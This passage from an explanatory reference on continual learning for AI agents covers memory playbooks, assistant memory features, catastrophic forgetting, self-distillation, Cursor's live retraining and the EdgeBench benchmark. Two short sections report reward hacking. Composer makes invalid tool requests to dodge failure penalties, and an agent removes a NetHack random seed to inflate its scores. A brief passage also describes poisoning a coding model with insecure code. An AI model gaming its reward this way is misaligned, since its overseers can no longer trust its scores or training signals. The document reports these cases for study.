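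Their alternative, ACE, keeps a playbook of short, separate entries and never rewrites the whole document. The same model plays three roles in updating it. The Generator attempts a task and points out which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector works out what went right or wrong in the attempt. The Curator writes the lessons as new entries or corrections. An ordinary program, not a language model, then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it did harm.

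The bookkeeping agent's entry about cents might be marked "helped 40, harmed 0" when the client changes its software. The harmed count would then rise over the next few invoices, giving the Reflector a reason to correct that entry without changing the others.

Zhang and colleagues also object to keeping notes short. Systems that automatically improve a model's instructions tend to drift towards generic advice, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which adds no new information. They argue that a language model does better with a long, detailed playbook, because it can pick out what is relevant when it reads the task. A long playbook also costs less than its length suggests, since providers can reuse the processing of text that a model has read before. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse covered about 92% of the input text and cut the total input cost by 83%. Zhang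 and colleagues accept that some tasks need only one short rule.

ACE still needs to find out whether an attempt worked, either from a clear signal such as a program crash or from correct answers. Without either, the playbook can fill up with false lessons, and on one financial task the model did slightly worse with the playbook than without it.

### Saved skills

Huang and colleagues distinguish records of particular events, general facts, and procedures. A saved skill is a procedure, stored as a file of instructions, often with code, that the harness loads when a task needs it. A skill for the bookkeeping agent could include a small program that works out the unit by comparing a new client's first invoice with the matching bank payment. The model still has to decide when to run the program, but the program will do the calculation the same way every time, whereas a model following a written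 reminder to be careful with units may not.

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 as a way to teach Claude repeatable workflows, and made the format an open standard that December, according to its *Release notes* (2026). People write many of these skills, and a skill that an accountant writes for an agent is an instruction. A skill counts as learning from experience only if the agent, or a system that reads its sessions, works out the procedure from what happened. Huang and colleagues describe a growing body of research in which agents create and revise their own skills this way. An intermediate case is a report, available to Anthropic's business customers, that lists repeated patterns in their staff's use of Claude that might be worth turning into shared skills.

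### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude remember

Most individual users of the three main assistants now have some form of memory switched on unless they turn it off.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which ChatGPT usually added to only after a clear cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and builds a picture of the user. The 2026 version revises memories as time passes, so "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes "you went to Singapore in July 2026". Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected applications such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not keep every detail, and that the summary users can inspect may omit things ChatGPT remembers. As OpenAI extended memory of past chats to free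 users in 2025, BGR reported that memory was on by default except in the EU and some other European countries. In healthcare and other regulated workspaces, the newer memory is off until an administrator allows it.

Gemini users can save facts directly with instructions such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini can also refer to past chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending this feature to free users everywhere except Europe. It reached the UK in April, and Google says in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* that the feature is on by default. If users grant access, Gemini also draws on their Gmail, photos and search history, according to Google's *Make the switch*.

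According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. Until July 2026, Claude wrote a summary of a user's chats once a day. It now keeps short topic files and updates them during the conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat starts with the new date. Users can read, edit or delete each file. Those on paid plans can also have Claude search their old conversations for details that aren't in the topic files.

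All three products mainly remember facts about the user. Huang and colleagues call this user-centric memory and distinguish it from agent-centric memory, which keeps what an agent has learned from its own work. An assistant that remembers a user's camera can recommend a flash that fits it, but it has not become better at advising photographers in general. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. These are reasonable goals for an assistant, but they don't measure whether ChatGPT gets better at a kind of task after doing it.

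### Anthropic's dreaming

Anthropic also has a process called dreaming, which is closer to agent-centric memory. It launched in May 2026 for Managed Agents, a service that companies use to build their own agents. These agents can already write notes as they work, but each note reflects only one session, and over time the notes accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries.

To start a dream, a developer chooses a memory store and one to a hundred transcripts of past sessions. A Claude model reads them all and writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding any patterns it finds. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. If five bookkeeping agents had each come across a different client that lists prices in cents, a dream could add a general rule to check the unit for every new client. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says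 that a single agent cannot see patterns such as repeated mistakes and working methods that several agents have arrived at.

A dream rewrites all of an agent's notes, the same operation that caused the collapse in AppWorld. Anthropic guards against this by leaving the old store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two versions and discard the new one. But developers can also let dreaming update the memory automatically, and then nobody checks the result before the agents use it.

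Dreaming is not on by default. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, it is still a research preview, available for selected models. The main published result comes from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. In Harvey's own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks once they could remember tricks for handling particular file types and tools. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have started at about 17% or lower. They were probably failing because of problems that a few notes could fix, so the result is weak evidence of how dreaming would affect an agent that already works well.

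### Patel's saxophone

Under this reference's definition, stored text counts as learning if it measurably improves later work. It is less clear whether text can capture enough of what a worker learns on the job. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that it cannot, and that this severely limits how useful language models are.

Patel argues that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, more than because of their raw intelligence. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. However much he adjusted their instructions, the models did not improve over the following months as a human editor who started at that level would, so he kept employing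 people. He concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel illustrates the problem with a child learning the saxophone. She blows into it, listens to the sound and adjusts. He then imagines that each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that no student would learn this way, however good the notes became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

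He gives two examples from his own work. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. It began to make good suggestions after he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the results, but it did not retain what it had picked up about his style once the session ended. After Claude Code compacted a long session into a summary, it would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary did not give the reason for the change.

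The Claude Code problem looks fixable, because the reason for a change usually fits in a sentence and the summary just left it out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* putting the reason in a comment next to the code, where the agent will see it whenever it considers changing that code. He had not tested this but thought it ought to work.

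Style is harder to write down, since Patel might not be able to describe his own. But the model did pick it up within the session from the paragraphs he had rewritten. Mowshowitz proposes saving a collection of such examples and starting every session with them. If that works, text can preserve Patel's style, though it would have to be samples of his writing because a summary would lose it.

The student in the saxophone example is also a complete beginner, whereas language models often have most of the skill a job needs and lack only information about the particular user or firm. A professional saxophonist could read a page of notes on how a band plays a song and follow them that evening. The comparison works better for skills a model lacks, but even there Mowshowitz points out differences. The notes can run to millions of tokens, and the teacher can send in the same student, in the same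 state of mind, as many times as necessary. The student can also write software, so a program could contain the skill even if the model never acquired it. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone.

In a comment on Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the lack of learning was the main obstacle for most tasks. In programming, agents in mid-2025 did worse than people who had three hours for a task, usually because the agents handled long tasks badly or got confused. If those were the reasons, better memory would have helped them only a little. But the lack of learning should matter more as models overcome those weaknesses.

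### Lambert's and Amodei's replies

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models will not learn as people do but thinks they will not have to, just as aviation no longer tries to build a bird. He calls continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He says models already pick up subtle information from their context, but almost nobody has collected the relevant information about their job and given it to one. Lambert had never tried this himself, although everything he had published in the newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window. With memory across chats, connections to people's work records and better retrieval, he expects models to adapt so quickly that the result will be indistinguishable from continual learning.

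Companies have since built much of this, including the memory features and the connections to email and files described above. Lambert himself thinks that harder work, such as original research in biology, requires ways of acting that models have to learn from scratch in training. His reply is therefore much more convincing for jobs in which the model lacks information than for those in which it lacks skill.

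Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in an interview with Patel in February 2026 that continual learning may not be needed. Training on a wide range of tasks gives a model skills that carry over to new ones, and a million tokens of context hold as much as a person could read in days or weeks. Amodei thought these two things might be enough for most of what people want from AI, though he was not certain, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

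Amodei's comparison with reading is partly fair, because an agent can take in a firm's manuals, emails and past projects much faster than a new employee can. But those documents contain only what somebody wrote down, and a new employee also learns by trying things and seeing what happens. To learn the same lessons, the agent would have to do the work itself and keep a good record of the results.

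### Which lessons fit in text

Facts, exceptions, deadlines and clearly stated preferences are easy to write down. So are the reasons for past decisions, as long as somebody thinks to record them. A procedure can be written down if its steps can be listed, and it is even better to write it as a program. These cover most of what the bookkeeping agent needs to learn about each client.

Knowledge that people cannot easily explain is hard to write down, but examples may convey some of it. A film editor who cannot say why a cut works could still save several hundred pairs of clips, before and after editing, for a model to study. Whether that is enough depends on how well the model learns from examples in its context, which varies between models. Later models may therefore be able to learn some lessons from saved examples that today's models cannot.

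Skills made up of many small judgements are the least promising to keep as text. People have written down advice about Go for centuries, and nobody becomes a master just by reading it. AlphaZero learned to judge positions by adjusting its weights slightly over millions of games, and no one knows how to write that judgement down as notes that would let another player match it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in ACE, where the playbook will not contain a useful lesson if no model can draw one from the attempts. An agent could still keep records of its attempts at such a skill, but it would probably have to use them to change its weights in order to improve much.

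## Keeping lessons in the model's weights

A skill that nobody can write down may have to go into the weights, but developers rarely let a deployed model update its weights as it works. New training tends to damage what the network has already learned, and over a long period it can make the network worse at learning. A model that keeps changing is also harder to test and more expensive to serve.

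### How new training overwrites old knowledge

Each training step reduces the error on the current example, without regard to examples that are absent. A network with two weights is enough to show the damage. Suppose it predicts how many places to move the decimal point in an invoice price:

places = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 for every invoice, and *x*₂ is 1 only for the client whose software lists prices in cents. The right answer is 2 for that client and 0 for all others. After each example, training changes each weight by

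change in *w*ᵢ = −η × (prediction − right answer) × *x*ᵢ

where η is the step size, here 0.5.

Both weights start at zero, and the first example is an invoice from the client that uses cents. The network predicts 0 instead of 2, so both weights rise to 1, and it now predicts 2 for that client. Next it trains only on other clients' invoices. It predicts 1 for these instead of 0, so *w*₁ falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and eventually almost to zero, while *w*₂ stays at 1 because its input is 0. The network now handles ordinary invoices correctly, but it moves the decimal point only one place for the first client and turns 125000 into $12,500.

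This is called catastrophic forgetting. The network could have handled both tasks, since *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 2 gives the right answer every time, and training on a mixture of invoices would have found those values. It forgot the earlier task because both tasks use *w*₁ and the later examples contained nothing about the earlier one. Large models have billions of weights, but their tasks share weights too.

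Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) accept that replay works but call it inefficient, because the number of old examples to retrain on grows with the model's experience. An older alternative, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

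### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new material, whether or not it remembers the old. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Each network trained on thousands of small tasks in a row, learning in each to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

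In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for only about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings never changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time. This is a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's plan for agents that learn for years from one stream of experience.

Many units inside these networks had become almost inactive or had come to duplicate one another. Training starts from random weights, which give the units variety, and the standard algorithm gradually uses that variety up. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. It tracks each unit's usefulness as a running average of

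|unit's output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

The algorithm periodically gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the reset does not disturb what the network already does, and does not reset the unit again until it has had time to learn. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. A simple penalty on large weights also helped in many cases.

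These networks were small, because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, came closer with language models of 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens at a time, and regularly tested how efficiently a copy learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. Every model eventually got worse at learning it, the larger ones later. The onset roughly followed

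*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

where *P* is the number of weights, leaving out the table that represents tokens, and *T* is the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore postpones the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion, though both sizes are well beyond those tested.

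The decline was also fairly small, whereas Lin and colleagues saw severe forgetting within a thousand training steps. Forgetting therefore looks more urgent than loss of plasticity for language models. Continual backpropagation does not directly address forgetting, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list the method only as a possible remedy for the loss of plasticity they found.

### Why developers keep deployed weights frozen

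Even if the model forgot nothing, keeping separate weights for each user would be expensive. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would need 14 petabytes. Providers also save money by processing many users' requests together on one copy of the model, which is harder if every user's weights differ.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the storage. It freezes a table of weights *W* and learns a small correction:

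*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are long, thin tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and *B* has 16 columns, the correction contains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But somebody still has to pay for each user's training.

Testing is a bigger obstacle, because narrow training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on chemistry questions in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3 to 35.3. A developer would have to check for such damage after every update. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions, and puts each through automated tests, use by its own staff and experiments with customers. It could not do that for a million personal models that changed every day.

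Privacy is another difficulty, since nobody can reliably remove a customer's information from the weights. If customers share a model, it might also repeat one customer's information to another.

Some people would also feed the model bad data on purpose. If a coding model learns from the suggestions that users accept, attackers could use a group of accounts to keep accepting insecure code until the model suggested it to everyone. If each user had a personal model, the harm would stay with one user, but that user's model would have less data to outweigh a malicious document.

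### Changing only a few memory slots

One way to limit forgetting is to change very few weights. Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which the model looks up only a few for each token. When they taught it a new fact, they froze everything except the slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. They scored each slot by

(slot's share of look-ups in the new text) × log[(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)]

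where *N* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and *n* is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every batch used scores zero, because log 1 = 0, so training leaves it alone. For a slot that only nine batches used, the multiplier is about 4.6.

Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion weights. They trained it with ordinary next-token prediction on paraphrases of each fact, changing 500 slots at a time. Its score on other general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% when all the weights could change. It also learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with either of those methods. The slots had to be chosen carefully, because the model still forgot a great deal when training could change every slot that the new text used.

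That model had its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already-trained models and also finds minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged the models' reasoning. Both papers mainly test factual knowledge. It is less clear that a skill made up of many small judgements would fit in a few hundred slots.

### Learning from the model's own answers

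Shenfeld and colleagues let all the weights change but train the model on its own writing. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate an expert's text, which may be very unlike what it would have written. In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's example answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The basic quantity to reduce is

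*L*(θ) = *D*_KL(π_θ(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*))

where *x* is the question, *c* is the example, and *D*_KL measures how far apart the student's and teacher's probabilities are. (In practice, swapping the two distributions worked better.)

The method works because the model can already learn from an example in its context. On one task, choosing the right software tool, it solved 42% of problems alone and all of them with an example. The teacher's output also stayed about twice as close to the original model's as that of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model three skills separately and averaged its scores on six tests of older abilities:

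| Training | Science: new skill / old abilities | Tool use: new skill / old abilities | Medicine: new skill / old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and it lowered scores on older abilities by at most one point. It also let one model learn all three skills in turn, whereas ordinary fine-tuning weakened each skill once training on the next began. Theorists are still working out how the two methods differ, for example in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026).

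This suggests a way to move a lesson from a note into the weights. The bookkeeping agent with its note about cents could teach the same agent without the note. In a similar experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. An unchanged model that was always given the right article scored slightly higher, at 91%, but that result assumes retrieval never fails.

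Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It worked poorly on a model with three billion weights, which learned too little from examples to be a good teacher. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." even when they had been given no text. Above all, the method needs good demonstrations, and an agent that has just made a mistake usually has none.

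### Models that write their own training material

Raw text is often poor training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on short passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. Its accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Their system, SEAL, teaches the model to turn a passage into better training material. The model writes several sets of implications of the passage, and SEAL uses LoRA to train a separate copy of the model on each set. It then tests the copies with questions about the passage and uses the set that produced the most accurate copy as an example of how to write such material.

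After two rounds of this, the model's own material raised accuracy to 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for material it wrote before the rounds and 46.3% for material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. SEAL therefore improved how the model learns as well as what it knows.

However, SEAL has no protection against forgetting. As Zweiger and colleagues added passages one at a time, accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined but did not collapse. Training is also slow because testing one set takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five sets for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which an agent's daily work rarely supplies.

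*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle rewrite its harness in the same way, but the paper's experiments, like SEAL's, cover only training data and settings.

### Weights that change as the model reads

Test-time training updates a model while it is in use. A standard model looks back at every earlier token before it produces the next one, which becomes slow in a long context. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that looks back only about 8,000 tokens and stores older material in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step to better predict the text it has just read. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a frozen layer that protects earlier knowledge. The original training also included these updates,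 so that the model would start with weights that improve quickly.

With 128,000 tokens of context, a version with three billion weights predicted text slightly better than a standard model and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found a passkey hidden in the text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. The weights captured the general character of the text but lost most of its exact details. A bookkeeping agent that learned this way might pick up how a firm describes expenses, but it would still need a file for invoice numbers.

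The model starts each new document from its original weights, so reading one cannot permanently damage its old abilities. Reading a document also leaves no lasting lesson unless someone saves the changed weights.

Most of the evidence for these methods does not show whether an agent can learn from its own work, for example by discovering that a client uses cents and then getting the next invoice right. Asawa and colleagues note that researchers have tested the methods on predicting text, absorbing supplied facts or performing a new task after training on examples of it. Asawa and colleagues' own benchmark results cover only systems that keep their lessons as text.

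### Cursor's live retraining

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does retrain deployed models on live feedback. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and users accept or reject each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

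0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The model that came out of this process made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when to stay silent.

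Cursor later extended the method to Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights and checks the new version for lost abilities before release. In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the comparison does not show how much any single update contributed.

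Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the training, which is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton expect people to make.

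Every Cursor user gets the same updated model. Training a bookkeeping agent this way would improve habits that help most firms, but the lesson that one client uses cents would be lost among millions of ordinary invoices. A model that learned from one firm alone could keep that lesson, but it would train on a narrow set of similar examples, which is when forgetting is worst. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would fall between these two designs.

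### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, they justify this goal with their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other equally complex agents. Any agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation. A good approximation has to fit the agent's current part of the world, so the agent must keep learning as it moves and as things change.

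Javed accepts Cursor's models as examples of continual learning but considers the approach inefficient for users who want to teach a model something specific. He says such a user should not have to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the model learns. Updating a whole model on one person's example would damage its other knowledge, and Cursor avoids this by combining data from many users.

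Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure is to keep adding new random units, as continual backpropagation does, and to give every weight its own step size. The network would learn these step sizes, and most would be tiny. In the invoice network, if *w*₁ had a step size near zero from the start, training on invoices in cents would raise *w*₂ to 2 and leave *w*₁ at 0. The network would then already give correct answers for ordinary invoices and would have nothing to overwrite.

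The idea is promising, but "totally curable" goes beyond the published evidence. Dohare and colleagues tested whether networks could keep learning, not whether they remembered. In one of their main experiments, they kept training the network on all the old pictures so that forgetting would not affect the result. Javed also says that developers cannot simply add the new algorithms to existing models and would have to train a large model from scratch with them. Sutton hopes to combine the parts successfully within a couple of years.

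The big world hypothesis is hard to dispute as a claim about knowledge, but it does not show where an agent should store what it learns. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, suggests keeping common skills in shared weights and personal information in the context. Javed replies that the weights must be able to change too. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet. Notes would not help much with relearning to walk, though they suit most of what an office agent has to learn about a new client.

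### The case for periodic retraining

Developers can also keep up with a changing world by retraining a shared model at intervals and using text to supply it with information about what happens in between. They can mix old data with the new to limit forgetting, and remove private or malicious material before training. Because users share the model, one round of tests covers all of them, and developers can go back to the previous version if a new one turns out badly.

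The main drawbacks are cost and delay. Dohare and colleagues note that retraining a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. But developers can often start from an existing model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, a larger named release from May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, the open model it had also used for Composer 2. Cursor can therefore make small improvements through frequent updates and bigger ones through occasional releases.

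As the interval between retraining runs shrinks, periodic retraining and continual learning become hard to tell apart. For a lesson that helps every programmer, a five-hour wait hardly matters. But a shorter interval doesn't help with a skill that only one firm needs and nobody can write down, because developers have little reason to teach it to a shared model. Oak Lab's approach would have its clearest advantage with such skills, if its algorithms can learn from one user's experience without damaging the rest of the model.

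## How much agents learn within one long task

Even with fixed weights, a model can learn a lot during a long task through its context and the files it saves. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this kind of learning. EdgeBench tracks how an agent's score rises over half a day or more of work on one task, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves an agent needs to master a game it has never seen.

In both, the agent starts each task with nothing saved from earlier ones, so even a perfect score would not show that the agent had kept a lesson after a run ended. Continual Learning Bench tests for this with sequences of tasks.

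### EdgeBench's tasks and feedback

In July 2026, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, published *EdgeBench*, a set of 134 tasks that can each occupy an agent for at least 12 hours. Of these, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimization (finding a good solution among far too many to check), 19 in professional work such as finance and law, and 13 in formal mathematics, while 8 are games. Human experts would need an estimated 57 hours per task on average, and up to 320 hours for the longest.

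The agent gets feedback in two loops. In the inner loop, it tests and revises its own work as often as it chooses, running code and reading the errors. In the outer loop, it submits the work to a judge, a separate system with hidden tests or private grading criteria, which returns a score and sometimes a diagnosis. The agent cannot see the judge's files and may have to wait before submitting again. On a software task, the inner loop might use the project's own tests and the outer loop a larger hidden set. On a legal or financial document, the judge applies a grading rubric and returns comments like those a client would give. The evaluation software also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result.

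In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, about once every three minutes. Few jobs provide this much feedback. A bookkeeping agent, for example, might wait a month for a bank statement.

Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model made three 12-hour attempts at each task, and some further runs lasted 28 or 72 hours. The analysis covers about 38,000 hours of interaction.

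### A learning curve that flattens

Progress on a single task is usually irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. But when Zhu and colleagues averaged all the tasks, each model's score closely followed a smooth curve:

S(*t*) = S_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the agent has been working, and S(*t*) is the average of the best scores it has reached by then, on a scale of 0 to 100. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and *t*_mid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling. The exponent β sets how sharply the score rises around *t*_mid when plotted against the logarithm of time.

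Suppose S_max is 60, *t*_mid is one hour and β is 0.8. After two hours, (*t*_mid / *t*)^β is 0.5^0.8, or about 0.57, so the score is 60 / 1.57 ≈ 38. The same calculation gives about 53 after 12 hours and 56 after 24. The agent gains about 38 points in the first two hours, 15 in the next ten and 3 in the last twelve.

The measured scores have much the same shape:

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
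|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Every model reached at least 69% of its 12-hour score within two hours. GPT-5.4 needed 12 hours to match Opus 4.8's two-hour score, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reached it. Extra time is therefore a poor substitute for a better model, at least on this scale.

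The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score over time. Such a close fit is partly expected, because an average of many best-so-far scores can only rise and usually rises smoothly. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with a typical error of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the published formula. A straight line against the logarithm of time, which never levels off, had a typical error of 0.72. There is good evidence that learning slows down, but much weaker evidence for this exact formula.

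Zhu and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the remaining 5.5, with a typical error below one point for every model. But little change was left to predict, since Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth. The formula also fitted the 72-hour runs well, which is a harder test, though those runs covered only 18 tasks and two models.

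### Why learning might follow this curve

Zhu and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model of a task as a network of many small achievements, each worth some points. The achievements an agent has already unlocked help it unlock others. In a mathematical proof, for example, a finished lemma makes later steps easier. Let *x* be the fraction of the attainable points the agent has unlocked. The agent has little to build on at the start, when *x* is small, and little left to gain near the end, when 1 − *x* is small.

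If help spreads fairly evenly through the network, the expected rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). The derivation also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. Progress then depends on the logarithm of time, so going from 12 hours to 24 counts for as much as going from one hour to two. Together these assumptions give

d*x* / d(log *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*)

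Dividing both sides by *x*(1 − *x*) and integrating gives

log(*x* / (1 − *x*)) = β log(*t* / *t*_mid)

and solving this for *x* gives 1 / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^β). Multiplying by S_max turns the fraction into a score. A real task has a limited number of achievements, some of them large, so its own curve has steps. Averaging over many tasks smooths these out, but the average keeps the same formula only if most tasks reach their midpoints at similar times and progress at similar speeds.

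This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments do not test it directly, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure which achievements help with which others. They also expect the formula to fail on tasks with severe bottlenecks, where the agent can make no further progress until it solves one particular problem.

In the worked example, the agent's gains shrink as its score approaches the ceiling of 60, which it never passes however long it runs. Going from 12 hours to 24 closes about two-fifths of the remaining gap, and the next doubling closes about the same share of a smaller gap. However, the ceiling, S_max, is fitted to one model with one set of tools, and Zhu and colleagues say it need not be an absolute limit.

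The slowdown also comes partly from the tasks, since each has a fixed number of points to win. Silver and Sutton expect an agent's experience to get richer as the agent improves, and one bounded task cannot provide that. The curve is therefore evidence against the idea that an agent can master any task just by working on it longer. It is much weaker evidence about agents that move on to new and harder tasks.

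### Learning or repeated luck?

A best-so-far score can rise even if the agent learns nothing, because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. While building the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent exploit this in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

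To separate learning from luck, one experiment had Opus 4.8 work on each of 17 tasks in two ways, for 12 hours each way. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, with everything deleted between them, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarted ones 36.1.

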